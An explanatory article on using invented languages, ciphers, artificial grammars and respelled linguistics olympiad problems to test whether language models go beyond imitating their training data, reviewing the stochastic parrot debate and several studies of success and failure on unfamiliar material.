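# Testing language models with invented languages to rule out imitation of training data

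## What the test is and what it is meant to rule out

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can use them to write. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from vast collections of web pages, books and computer code. When such a model answers a hard question well, it may have a general ability, or its training text may have included the same question, or a very similar one, with its answer. One way to find out is to test the model on material that its training text is unlikely to have covered, such as a newly invented language, and see whether it still does well. Psychologists ran tests of this kind on children and students decades before anyone ran them on language models, and several of the difficulties they met have recurred in the tests of language models.

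### How a model learns to write

Training begins with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into the chunks a model reads and writes. These chunks, called tokens, are often parts of words. A common word like "dog" is usually one token, while a made-up word like "mipro" may be split into two or three. At each point in the training text, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most commercial models are trained further on instructions and rated answers, but they still produce text one token at a time.

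Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the text's successive tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is higher for a sentence in an invented language than for ordinary English prose, at least until the prompt has explained the language.

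Training measures only how much probability the model gives the right token, not how the model arrives at that probability. A model can predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because the word has often followed that phrase. For the last line of a long sum that appears nowhere in the training text, a method of adding would work better than a memory of other sums. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, conclude that plausible output alone does not reveal the mechanism behind it. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, give the example of a model that copies a paragraph from its training set. The paragraph will be highly coherent, but only because the model has learned how to copy.

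*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that people make sense of language by imagining what the writer believes and intends, even when the text has no writer with beliefs or intentions. A reader's feeling that an answer shows comprehension is therefore weak evidence that it does.

### Made-up words

Researchers used invented material to rule out memory long before language models existed. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), the psycholinguist Jean Berko asked whether young children have rules for plurals and past tenses or have merely stored the forms they hear. Children may have memorised a real plural such as "witches", so Berko made up words such as "gutch", whose plural, "gutches", they could not have memorised. She showed children between four and seven a picture of a bird-like animal and told them that it was a wug. She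 then showed them a picture of two of the animals and asked them to complete the sentence "There are two ____."

Ninety-one percent of the children said "wugs", but only 36% said "gutches", and most of the others repeated the singular. The children did equally badly with "tass", a word made up to resemble "glass", although 91% of them could give the plural of "glass" itself. The comparison with "glass" is an early example of a matched control, which presents the same problem in a familiar form to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. It ruled out the possibility that the children could not pronounce the ending or had not understood the question. Berko could therefore conclude that they had a working rule for the most common plural endings but had only memorised examples of the rarer one.

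An invented word rules out memory of that word, but not memory of similar words. "Wug", for example, rhymes with "bug" and "rug". When Berko asked adults for the past tense of the invented verb "gling", 75% of them said "glang" or "glung", relying on familiar past tenses such as "sang" and "clung".

### The same test for a language model

The precaution has to be stricter for a language model, which is trained on far more language than any child hears. Its training distribution is the range of text that developers trained it on, including how often patterns occur in that text. English sentences with the subject before the verb are very common in it. Sentences in Klingon, the language invented for *Star Trek*, are much rarer but also present, so a model may already have seen an invented language in training.

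An input is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training distribution in a stated respect, such as spelling, grammar, task or content. The difference is a matter of degree. "Uif eph tmffqt" is "The dog sleeps" with every letter moved one place along the alphabet. It is an example of an enciphered language, which keeps the structure of a real language but systematically replaces its letters or words. The grammar is ordinary, and the spelling is only somewhat unusual because letter-shifting ciphers are a popular puzzle.

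A test might use a small invented language, also called a constructed language or conlang. The prompt explains that *mip* means "dog" and *tasu* means "sleep", that the verb comes first, and that nouns form their plural with *-ro*. The model must then translate "Dogs sleep", and the right answer is *tasu mipro*. A model that works this out from the explanation is doing in-context learning, which means picking up a task from material in the prompt with no change to its weights. If somebody had posted the same grammar and sentences on a web forum, and the training data included that forum, the test would suffer from contamination, which is the presence of test material or something close to it in the training data. If the model fails, a matched control with Spanish words and rules would help to show whether the unfamiliar language caused the failure.

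### Four things people call imitation

The claim that a model "only imitates" can mean at least four things, and testing the model on unfamiliar input gives stronger evidence about some of them than others.

Verbatim copying is the simplest form of imitation. A model could produce *tasu mipro* this way only if the string were in its training data. McCoy and colleagues measured how often models copy by checking whether runs of consecutive words or tokens (n-grams) in their output also appeared in their training sets. GPT-2, a model from 2019, sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. The researchers suspected that such copying happens mostly with text that is repeated in the training set. One 100-word run, from a series of near-identical encyclopaedia articles about a boat race, occurred 56 times in the training set of the three smaller models they studied, and all three reproduced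 it. But long copies were uncommon. Most runs of five words or more were new, and 74% of the sentences from one of the smaller models had an overall grammatical structure not found in any training sentence. The models were small by present standards, and the analysis covered the form of the text, not its meaning.

A model may also rely on surface statistics, meaning which words and symbols tend to occur together. Such a model might answer *mips tasu*, because English puts the subject first and often ends its plurals in *-s*. It might also shuffle the words in the prompt and occasionally be right by luck. The same study found some evidence that models favour familiar combinations over short spans. Only 2% to 3% of the word pairs in the smaller models' output were new, against 6% in comparable human text. Surface imitation means producing output by verbatim copying or from co-occurrence, without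 using the meaning of the instruction.

A model may also reuse a known procedure. The web has grammars of real verb-first languages such as Welsh, textbook exercises with word-by-word translations, and linguistics competition puzzles with their solutions. A model trained on these could have learned a routine (look up the words, add the endings, put them in the stated order) that it then runs on *mip* and *tasu*. It would be using the content of the instruction without copying any sentence, but the skill itself would have come ready-made from the training data.

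Lastly, a model may use abstract patterns. It would represent "plural" or "subject" internally, independently of particular words, and combine these representations as the prompt requires, even where the training data offer no routine for doing so. Some people call this imitation too, because the patterns came from text. Zimmerman and colleagues answer that if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, nearly everything counts as pattern matching. They also see no sharp line between superficial and abstract patterns, so the categories here differ by degree.

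An unfamiliar input can rule out verbatim copying if the answer is missing from the training data. It can rule out surface statistics if the tester designs the task so that familiar word patterns lead to a wrong answer, as English word order does with *tasu mipro*. Reuse of a procedure is harder to rule out, because the task must be new as well as the language, and searching the training data for a string is much easier than searching it for every similar task. A person who follows the rules for *mip* and *tasu* presumably uses abstract patterns too, so finding them in a model would hardly show that it is only imitating its training data.

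### The stochastic parrot

Much of this work responds to a phrase that Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021. A language model, they wrote, is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.)

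The description makes one claim about meaning and another about mechanism, and tests with invented languages bear only on the second. In slides from a talk, Bender (2024) repeats working definitions from earlier work with the linguist Alexander Koller: form is marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth, and meaning is a relationship between such form and something outside language. The training data contain only form, so on this view a model trained on them has no access to meaning. A perfect score on *mip* and *tasu* would not count against this argument, since the rules in the prompt, the question and the answer are all form. The claim about mechanism is that a model stitches together observed sequences according to how they combine, which has consequences for what it can and cannot write. The 2021 paper itself cites evidence of this sort: studies in which researchers removed accidental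 cues from language-understanding tests and so exposed what the models had been relying on.

Others take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to mean that surface regularities, such as which tokens occur together, ultimately explain everything a model does, and that it therefore cannot form abstractions. Zimmerman and colleagues, who set out to refute this stronger claim, call it the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis and distinguish it from the original paper. This is the version an invented language can test. If it is true, models should do badly wherever the surface regularities favour a wrong answer.

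### What a score is worth

A good score is stronger evidence against surface imitation when a surface imitator would rarely get the same score. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, measures the strength of that evidence.

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a test has 20 independent items. A surface imitator gets each item right with a probability of 5%, by lucky shuffling, and a rule-follower, who makes slips, gets it right with a probability of 60%. The model under test gets 12 right and 8 wrong. The ratio in favour of the rule-follower is

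(0.60 / 0.05)¹² × (0.40 / 0.95)⁸ ≈ 8.8 billion,

or about nine billion to one. Every right answer multiplies the odds by 12, and every wrong answer cuts them to about 42% of what they were. Somebody who had started out a million to one in favour of surface imitation would end up at about 9,000 to one against it. Nor does the model need to do well in the ordinary sense. Six right answers out of 20 would be a poor mark in an examination, yet they favour the rule-follower by about 16 to one. With five the balance tips slightly the other way.

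The figure of nine billion depends on the assumption that the surface imitator would get 5% of the items right. If it would get 20% right, the same result gives a ratio of about 2,000 to one, and at 40% the ratio is about five to one. The items must also be independent. If one lucky guess about word order settles half of them, the 20 items provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones would.

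The result changes if the imitator first maps the invented language onto English, word by word and ending by ending, then does what it would do with English, and also gets 60% of the items right. Every factor in the calculation is then 1, and so is the ratio, which means that twelve right answers favour neither hypothesis. More items of the same kind would not help, since 1,200 right answers out of 2,000 would also favour neither. The tester would need items for which the two hypotheses imply different scores, perhaps ones with a grammatical feature that has no English counterpart. A test of this kind rules out only those imitators that its designers have specified and whose scores they can predict.

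### A precedent from the 1960s

Experimental psychologists have already faced this problem with artificial grammars. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise arbitrary-looking strings of letters that followed a small set of rules about which letter may follow which. He then told them that there were rules and asked them to judge whether new strings obeyed them. In one widely used grammar of this type, MSSSSV is a legal string and MMVRX is not, because no legal string begins with the same letter twice. People do better than chance at this task, though they can say little about how they do it. Reber held that they had unconsciously absorbed the grammar's abstract structure.

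In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) soon offered a more modest explanation. They found that people's knowledge of letter pairs, measured with a recognition test, seemed sufficient to account for their performance. Believers in abstract knowledge could reply with transfer experiments, in which all the letters change between study and test, so that somebody who has memorised MSSSSV must now judge JDDDDB. The new strings are in effect an enciphered language and contain none of the memorised letter pairs, so many psychologists thought that success ruled out any learner that relied only on surface features.

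Success with new letters does not rule out a learner that stores only short fragments of the strings it has studied, as Redington and Chater (1996) showed with simple models in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*. Their models accept a string in new letters if some consistent one-to-one replacement of new letters by old ones turns every fragment of it into a stored fragment. A model that has stored only VX and XV will accept BFBF, with B standing for V and F for X, but will reject BFFB, for which no replacement works. On the materials from one experiment, people had sorted 56% of the strings correctly after the change of letters, where guessing gives 50%. A model that stored letter triples, with the beginnings and ends of strings marked, reached 67%. On another set, people had scored 59% and the same model reached 72%. Models that stored only pairs stayed at or very near 50%, so the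 transfer experiments had ruled out learners that store pairs but not those that store triples. Redington and Chater offered the models as a proof of feasibility and did not suggest that people think in this way.

They also objected that most studies had compared their participants with chance, assuming that people without training would score 50%. Five studies did test untrained people, and in two of them these people scored 56% and 57%, about as high as many reported transfer effects. The psychologist Don Dulany, who ran one of the two, suggested that American participants already knew some of the supposedly meaningless legal strings, such as MTV, from television. The 5% in the calculation above is a similar assumption, and anyone running a real test has to measure the actual figure.

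### The inputs and the dispute

Researchers have tested language models on several kinds of unfamiliar input. Each kind still contains something familiar, which a model that only imitates its training data could exploit.

| Kind of input | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Invented language | *tasu mipro* for "Dogs sleep", with the rules in the prompt | The language of the instructions; any feature shared with real languages |
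| Enciphered language | "Uif eph tmffqt" for "The dog sleeps" | Grammar, word order and content |
| Nonsense words in a real language | "There are two wugs" | The grammar and sound patterns of the host language |
| Rare language | A real language with few speakers and little writing | Related languages, and any grammar or text that is online |
| Randomly generated formal language | Letter strings like Reber's, from rules that a program picks at random | The general form of such rules; short-range patterns in the examples |
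| Esoteric programming language | Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | Standard algorithms; the language's published documentation |

There are four main positions on what the results show. The first, held by Zimmerman and colleagues, is that success on a well-designed task of this kind is evidence of more than surface imitation. Others give most weight to failure, and take a drop in performance on unfamiliar material as a sign that the model had depended on familiar text. A third group rejects the choice between pattern matching and understanding, because they think understanding may consist of enough of the right patterns. A fourth group would rather control the training data than the test, because a model that has learned many languages may translate an invented one into a language it already has. One way to do this is to use a vintage model, which is trained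 only on text from before a chosen date. If that date is 1930, for example, the training data contains no Python code.

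## The case that success shows more than surface imitation

A tester can write an instruction whose correct answer looks nothing like ordinary text. Anyone who understands the instruction can work out the answer, but a guess based on which words and letters usually go together will be wrong. If a language model gives the correct answer, the best explanation is that it used the instruction's meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues build their case on this argument.

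The researchers distinguish two ways text can be plausible. Similar strings may be common in writing, or the text may be what the prompt calls for. The two usually coincide, as when a model names the capital of France. The experiment separates them by asking for text that is improbable as a string but correct given the instruction. To count as using the meaning, a model only has to produce output governed by the content of the instruction. The researchers do not claim that models reason, or that they understand language as people do.

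### Rules without sample answers

Each prompt describes a fictional language in plain English and asks the model to write or translate something in it. The prompts give the model no solved examples to continue, except for one translation prompt that includes a worked example of a single word, which turned out to matter.

The team tested four models in five settings. It chose OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B because it expected them to do well, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data are public. It also included Meta's Llama 3 as a base model, one with no further training on instructions. The team tested Qwen both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its working before answering. In each setting, the team ran 50 independent attempts at each rule, spread at random over different wordings of the prompt. The team also searched eight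 large collections of training text and found none of the distinctive prompts or answers.

### Seeing rare letters and being told to use them

A model that writes a page full of letter pairs such as *qx* and *vj* may be following a rule. It may also be echoing the prompt, because words in a prompt tend to recur in the output. The researchers used three prompts to distinguish these explanations. In the baseline prompt, they asked only for a short story of 20 sentences. In the exposure prompt, they listed about 65 rare letter pairs, mentioned that one could make a new language out of them, and then asked for a story in English. In the language prompt, they gave the same list and asked for a story in the new language.

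Echoing alone would produce similar numbers of rare pairs after the exposure prompt and the language prompt. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs was about 0.002 after the exposure prompt and 0.566 after the language prompt. All 50 of its stories in the new language had a higher share than any of the 50 it wrote after mere exposure. However, exposure had a detectable effect in every model, and Llama's output did not differ reliably between the two prompts.

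Some of these figures come from output that the researchers cleaned by removing material that was not part of the story, such as repetitions of the prompt. People who know the hypothesis might do this in a way that favours it, but GPT-4o's figures are the same with and without cleaning. For Qwen with thinking, cleaning raises the median after the language prompt from 0.076 to 0.629, because the raw output includes long stretches of working in English. Even the raw figure is well above the 0.030 that Qwen reached after exposure. Because of a copying error, two of the exposure prompt's three wordings were identical, so this control covers less variety than the researchers intended. They have since made corrected runs but have not yet reported the results. The missing wording is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as GPT-4o's.

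The story rules therefore rule out simple echoing, but they are weaker evidence about meaning than they appear from the numbers. The exposure prompt ends by asking for a story "in English", which might be enough to make a model that only imitates surface patterns return to ordinary prose. The researchers concede that the prompts differ in more than the role they give to the letters. No one can check whether a page of rare pairs tells a story, and text made by shuffling items from the list would score about as well.

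### Verbs that do not belong

The double-verb rules change only one feature of English, by adding an extra verb ending in *-qw* to every clause. In the plain version of the prompt, this verb is irrelevant to the meaning of the sentence. The strict version adds that the verb should feel random and that the two verbs should not be closely related, synonymous or antonymous. The researchers prepared sample answers for their own use, partly by editing model output. One for the plain version includes "I walksqw run to the park", and one for the strict version includes "Birds chirped twerkqw in the trees".

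The team used cosine similarity to measure how related two verbs are. Programs can represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. For two lists u and v, the cosine similarity is u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the words have little in common. Over all settings, the median similarity between the marked verb and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.904 under the plain version to 0.197 under the strict one, with a steep fall in every setting.

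Verbs that appear close together in English are usually related in meaning, and the figure of 0.904 shows how strong this tendency is. When the prompt described the extra verb only as irrelevant, the models mostly chose one close in meaning to its neighbour. The strict version described a relation between verbs, without listing any to use or avoid, and the models' choices moved in the direction described. To do that, a model needs some representation of which verbs are alike, and the prompt has to affect how it uses that representation. The researchers accept that models learn such representations from which words occur together, but argue that acting on a comparison between two of them because a prompt asks for it goes beyond reproducing those patterns.

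The odd words were verbs, and they stood next to another verb in a sentence that was otherwise more or less normal English. A sceptic could argue that the word "random" might call up odd words by mere association, since lists of random words are common on the web, but association would also have to explain the words' part of speech and position.

This family also contains the best evidence about a base model. Llama's median fell from 0.871 to 0.341, but it produced only 68 correctly marked pairs under the plain version, compared with more than 1,000 in each of the other settings. The measure ignores some mistakes, such as GPT-4o's sentence "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", where the extra verb is suitably unrelated but the ending is on the wrong verb. GPT-4o also produced fewer usable pairs under the stricter rule, down from 1,085 to 594.

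### Translating into unfamiliar signs

The two translation rules have answer keys, so we can check whether an output is right. In the easier one, translate-1, the model receives a description of two invented languages, A and B, and has to translate two sentences meaning "Mary spoke to her mother. Her mother smiled." from A into B.

In language A, the first sentence, "Mary spoke to her mother", is *Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw*, with the verb at the end. Language B puts the verb in the middle. It names a relative by joining a pronoun, a marker meaning "before" for each generation back, and the person they are related to, so Mary's mother is *px* (she) + *mqi* (before) + *Mary*, or *pxmqiMary*. Both languages use the same three tense endings, but with different meanings. The ending *-qw* marks the past in A but the future in B, where the past is *-jx*. The correct translation is therefore *Mary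 gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary*. A model that copied the verb unchanged would have written "Mary will speak to her mother".

Models can also go wrong by copying the prompt's worked example, *vfmqimqiJohn*, which literally means "he before before John", or John's grandfather. In more than half of its 50 answers, GPT-4o wrote *vfmqimqiMary*, which means Mary's grandfather, where the correct meaning was Mary's mother. Given the same prompt, Qwen with thinking mostly got the pronoun and the number of generations right, so it was applying the rule rather than copying the example.

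The harder rule, dan-1, replaces the alphabet with digits and punctuation. The model must translate two sentences, one of which is "Her mother's cat was happy." The prompt spells the digits out as words ("nine", "eight"), but the answer must use numerals, so the model cannot assemble the answer from pieces of the prompt.

| English | Dan-1 | What the signs mean |
|---|---|---|
| Her | 354 | pronoun (3), female (5), possessive of a pronoun (4) |
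| mother's | 756 | male parent (7), female (5), possessive of any other word (6) |
| cat | 8 | cat (8) |
| was happy | 95! | be (9), past (5), positive emotion (!) |

The first sentence becomes 354075608095!- when each space is written as a zero and a dash is added at the end. The other sentence, "His cat's father was sad", becomes 3408607095#-, where # means negative emotion. In the first sentence, the digit 5 means "female" in two of the words and "past" in the verb, so replacing each word with a fixed sign would not be enough.

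The researchers scored both rules by counting short runs of characters in the output and the answer key, then comparing the counts using cosine similarity. The table gives the medians for all three families. The story figures are for uncleaned output.

| Setting | Share of rare pairs, exposure → language | Verb similarity, plain → strict | Translate-1 | Dan-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, thinking on | 0.030 → 0.076 | 0.906 → 0.167 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
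| GPT-4o | 0.002 → 0.566 | 0.907 → 0.232 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, thinking off | 0.042 → 0.396 | 0.902 → 0.220 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OLMo | 0.030 → 0.328 | 0.903 → 0.178 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Llama | 0 → 0.0004 | 0.871 → 0.341 | 0.39 | 0 |

Every setting scored far above random strings on translate-1, but copying the source text would too, because it shares the name *Mary* and most of two verbs with the correct translation. Scored on three-character runs, the untranslated source text gets about 0.4 against the correct translation, which is roughly what OLMo and Llama achieved. Their scores on this rule are therefore no evidence that they translated anything. Part of the fall from translate-1 to dan-1 is also an effect of the scoring, since copying earns nothing on dan-1.

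The measure can also be too harsh. In about a third of its 50 dan-1 answers, Qwen with thinking put the emotion mark before the tense digit, writing 9!5 where the key has 95!. According to the prompt, the mark attaches directly to the verb stem, so 9!5 is arguably the more literal reading. When answers are scored by counting three-character runs, one that differs from the key only in this way gets about 0.68. The researchers note that their keys may not be the only valid answers.

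Exact matches avoid both problems and are the strongest single piece of evidence in the study. Four of the 50 dan-1 answers from Qwen with thinking match the key in all 26 characters. A guesser that got each character right half the time, independently of the others, would produce the whole string about once in 67 million attempts. Copying cannot explain the matches either if the string was not in the training data.

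### Why four right answers might be enough

The researchers consider four correct answers in 50 enough to refute the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis. The hypothesis is a claim about everything a language model does, so one well-established exception disproves it, however often the model fails. They therefore did not look for the wording or settings that would give the best scores, and they treat their automatic checks as a lower bound on how often models follow the rules.

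For the same reason, the choice of models matters less than it might seem. Only four models were tested, all of them old by the standards of late 2026, and it is unclear which OpenAI model was used, because it is GPT-4o in the paper's text but GPT-4 in its table of model features. These would be serious defects in a study of how well language models handle invented languages. But an old model can serve as well as a new one to support the claim that some language model has done more than imitate the surface.

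An argument from existence doesn't show that a model is reliable. Somebody who needs a correct translation will care about the other 46 answers, and the study gives no reason to expect that a model that succeeds on one unfamiliar rule will succeed on the next. The argument also gives failures very little weight. The researchers suggest that a model may represent a rule and still be unable to produce the unlikely strings it requires. Qwen, for example, sometimes wrote *-sqw* where the rule required *-qw*, perhaps because *sq* is a common pair of letters in English. More failures of this kind would not refute the argument, so a critic has to explain the successes in some other way.

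The most obvious alternative explanation is that models were trained on countless instructions followed by obedient answers and are reproducing that pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues reply that a general habit of obeying instructions is not enough to carry out a particular one. They point out that they can follow instructions themselves, but could not follow any in an alien language without some way of representing what the instructions meant.

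Reuse of a known procedure, such as the word-by-word method for solving linguistics puzzles, is harder to rule out. The same model had a median of 0.65 with thinking mode and 0.05 without it, which fits this explanation. A model that applies such a procedure is doing more than surface imitation, but the exact matches do not show that it came up with the method itself.

The researchers also point out that scores fell as the rules became more complex, which one would expect if the models were working from the content of the rules. But scores also fell as the required output became less like English, which would also happen if the models were imitating surface patterns. In an exploratory analysis of seven rules, the best single predictor of a low score was whether the answer had to avoid ordinary English. The researchers conclude that models can go beyond surface patterns but that those patterns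 still strongly influence what they write. The order of the scores is compatible with that conclusion, but on its own it would not persuade a skeptic that models can go beyond surface patterns.

### Finding the rule in a made-up language

In these experiments the model receives the rules and has to produce the language. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, instead gave models words from a made-up language and asked for the rule behind them. Quanta Magazine (2025) presented the work as a challenge to the view that language models can use language but cannot analyse it in a sophisticated way. The results below come from a 2025 revision, which includes OpenAI's model o1. The journal version (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2025) appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* that December.

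The linguists constructed 30 miniature languages, each with 40 invented words that illustrate one rule about sounds. In one language, which includes the words *affo*, *amessi*, *uvvilis* and *hao*, a fricative (a hissing or breathy consonant such as *f*, *s*, *v* or *h*) doubles between two vowels. The *h* in *hao* stays single because it has a vowel on only one side. The linguists put a space between sounds in the prompt's word list so that the tokenizer was more likely to treat each sound separately, and they asked for a rule in the standard linguistic form "A becomes B in environment C".

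Three graduate students in linguistics marked each part of the answer as right or wrong, and the majority decided. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1 all identified the sound that changes, and what it changes into, in about 68% of cases. This is not very impressive, because the prompt had already named the sounds to look at. It did not name the environment, which a model could only work out by comparing the words. o1 identified the environment correctly in 19 of the 30 languages, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 each did so in four at most. For the doubling rule, GPT-4 answered that fricatives double before unstressed vowels, although nothing in the data indicated stress. Llama 3.1 answered that consonants double before any vowel, but *hao* contradicts this.

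According to Beguš and colleagues, memorisation cannot account for most of o1's performance, because they made up the words without reference to any human language. The words are indeed new, but many of the 30 rules are textbook processes, such as the loss of voicing at the end of a word, which turns a final *d* into a *t*. A model trained on textbooks could guess the usual environment for a rule from the sounds named in the prompt, without using the word list. The researchers could have measured how often such guessing succeeds by running the same prompts with the word lists removed. The results for the other three models offer a rough substitute. Their training data must also have included the textbook rules, yet none of them got more than four of the 30 right, by guessing or otherwise.

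A few of the rules rarely or never occur in real languages. These are more informative, because a guess based on the linguistic literature would tend to be wrong. One rule doubles fricatives between vowels. Another makes consonants voiced at the end of a word, the reverse of the textbook process. The linguists report that o1 found both.

The linguists ran three further tests, in which the models had to diagram the grammatical structure of newly written English sentences. o1's diagrams were correct 63% of the time for ambiguous sentences, 87% for sentences with phrases nested inside phrases of the same type, and 93% for sentences in which a word has moved from its usual place, like "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" None of the other models got much more than a third right on any test. The linguists suspect that o1 did better because it writes out its reasoning before answering.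 Thinking made a similar difference to Qwen on dan-1, but the evidence is less direct for o1 because it also differs from the models it was compared with in other ways.

Beguš and colleagues take for granted that o1 learned the notation and the general method of solving such problems from its training data. They wanted to know whether it could apply that method to material it had never seen, and it did so in 19 of 30 cases. They have published the 30 languages for use with other models, and expect them to remain useful until developers train new models on them.

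## The case that failure shows dependence on familiar text

Zimmerman and colleagues can set most failures aside because their argument needs only a few correct answers. A failure is harder to set aside when the same model has just solved the same problem in a familiar form. Suppose a student can solve a pair of equations in *x* and *y* but gets stuck when the teacher rewrites them with *p* and *q*. The second pair requires only steps the student has already done. The student must have learned something narrower than algebra, so the marks for the first pair overstated the student's ability.

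On this view, a general skill should survive a change of language that leaves the logic of a problem intact. If a model's score falls sharply after such a change, part of the original score depended on familiar text, and the size of the fall gives an estimate of how much. People who argue this way can accept that models have some general skill, because their claim is about how much of a good score that skill explains. Four exact matches on dan-1 therefore do not refute the claim. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to esoteric programming languages, randomly generated languages, respelled real languages, and invented languages.

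The fall needs a correction, because an unfamiliar version may be harder for anyone, whatever they have read. If a model scores M₁ on the familiar version and M₂ on the unfamiliar one, and people score H₁ and H₂, the model's excess fall is

(M₁ − M₂) − (H₁ − H₂).

If a model loses 30 points after a change to the problem and people lose 5, the model's excess fall is 25 points. If people also lose 30, the change probably just made the problem harder, and the model's fall is little evidence that it relied on familiar text.

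### Altered tasks and ciphers

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed one assumption in each of 11 standard tasks. For example, models had to add in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100, instead of base 10. The models had some success with the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the usual ones. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in letter-shifting ciphers. It decoded 51% of them when the hidden message was probable English and 13% when it was improbable, although the steps are the same. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), also by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's o1 was more accurate but showed the same effect. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more tokens on the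 improbable ones. A competent human decoder might also show some effect, because knowing English helps to catch slips. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test built on the same principle, which varies the size of the shift and mixes real words with nonsense words while requiring the same skill.

### Respelled olympiad problems

Linguistics olympiads are competitions for school students. A typical problem gives some words or sentences in a language the students are unlikely to know, with translations, and asks them to translate others. The examples contain everything a solver needs. A language model, however, may already know the language. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LINGOLY-TOO* that GPT-5 can translate Welsh, so a Welsh puzzle would not test whether the model can work out the rules from the examples.

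The team took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and respelled the puzzle language in each by swapping its letters with one another. They also removed the language's name and other clues to its identity. The test includes the original problems and up to six respellings of each, for a total of 6,995 question parts.

A careless respelling can ruin a puzzle. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which is used: *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı* (an *i* without a dot). The two vowels in each pair share a lip shape and a tongue position, so the suffix vowel resembles the one before it. A respelling can replace one pair with another, but it must not split a pair. The made-up example below turns *e, i* into *o, u*; *o, u* into *ö, ü*; *ö, ü* into *a, ı*; and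 *a, ı* into *e, i*. It also replaces *s* with *m*, *z* with *k*, *t* with *l* and *v* with *g*.

| English | Turkish | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| house, homeless | *ev*, *evsiz* | *og*, *ogmuk* |
| salt, without salt | *tuz*, *tuzsuz* | *lük*, *lükmük* |
| milk, without milk | *süt*, *sütsüz* | *mıl*, *mılmık* |
| taste, tasteless | *tat*, *tatsız* | *lel*, *lelmik* |

Someone who knows Turkish can fill in *sütsüz* without looking at the other rows, but to get *mılmık*, a solver has to notice that the suffix changes and work out what it depends on. The rule is the same as before, with the suffix taking the second vowel of the pair that contains the word's last vowel. Swapping the eight vowels at random would have removed this resemblance between suffix and word, and might have made the puzzle unsolvable.

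Team members with olympiad experience wrote separate constraints for each problem. They left unchanged people's names and any borrowed words that a solver might need to recognise, such as the Nepali *pēnsil*. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad then checked a sample of the respelled problems and confirmed that the original reasoning still solved them.

Only exact answers counted. In one problem, "your iguana", addressed to several people, translates as *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which has the wrong form of the possessive in the wrong place. A measure based on shared letters would have given this answer some credit, much as it did for untranslated text in translate-1.

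The best models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original problems. The highest score on the respelled problems was 0.48, by GPT-5. Writing out its reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.44 on the respelled problems with its thinking mode on and 0.30 with it off.

The pattern of the drops in score suggests that models had used their knowledge of the languages. Across models, scores fell by 0.59 on both a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and by 0.57 on an Italian one. At the two highest levels of difficulty, scores tended to fall more for languages with more speakers, which usually have more text online. Khouja and colleagues also deleted the examples from the prompts, which made the problems impossible to solve by reasoning. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original answers right, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. In one case it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales"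 into Welsh.

Remembering published solutions is a less likely explanation. The researchers obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online and tried them on four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.25 on the originals and 0.15 on the respelled versions, and GPT-4o fell from 0.16 to 0.09. The models could still have known the languages, even though they could not have seen the answers.

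Even so, a fall from 0.59 to 0.48 leaves about four fifths of the score intact. Khouja and colleagues also report a stricter score that counts only a model's worst result on each question across its different spellings. GPT-5 scored 0.29 on it, which they interpret as a sign of brittle reasoning. But random mistakes also lower this score. A solver who understood a problem but made a random mistake on one version in five would get all six versions right only 26% of the time.

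### How much people lose

Khouja and colleagues tested whether respelling also makes the problems harder for people, in a randomised trial with 172 monolingual English speakers. Each person received one of six easy problems, either in its original spelling or respelled. The average score was 5.7 points lower with the new spelling (16.0%) than with the original (21.7%).

Almost none of these people can have known Warlpiri or Kabyle, so most had no knowledge of the language for the respelling to disrupt. The researchers suggest that the new spellings looked stranger and discouraged people, who did hand in the respelled problems somewhat sooner. Knowing English may also have helped a little with the originals in Ligurian and Umbrian, which are related to Latin. Whatever the reason, some of the drop in the models' scores might have happened even if they had never seen the original languages.

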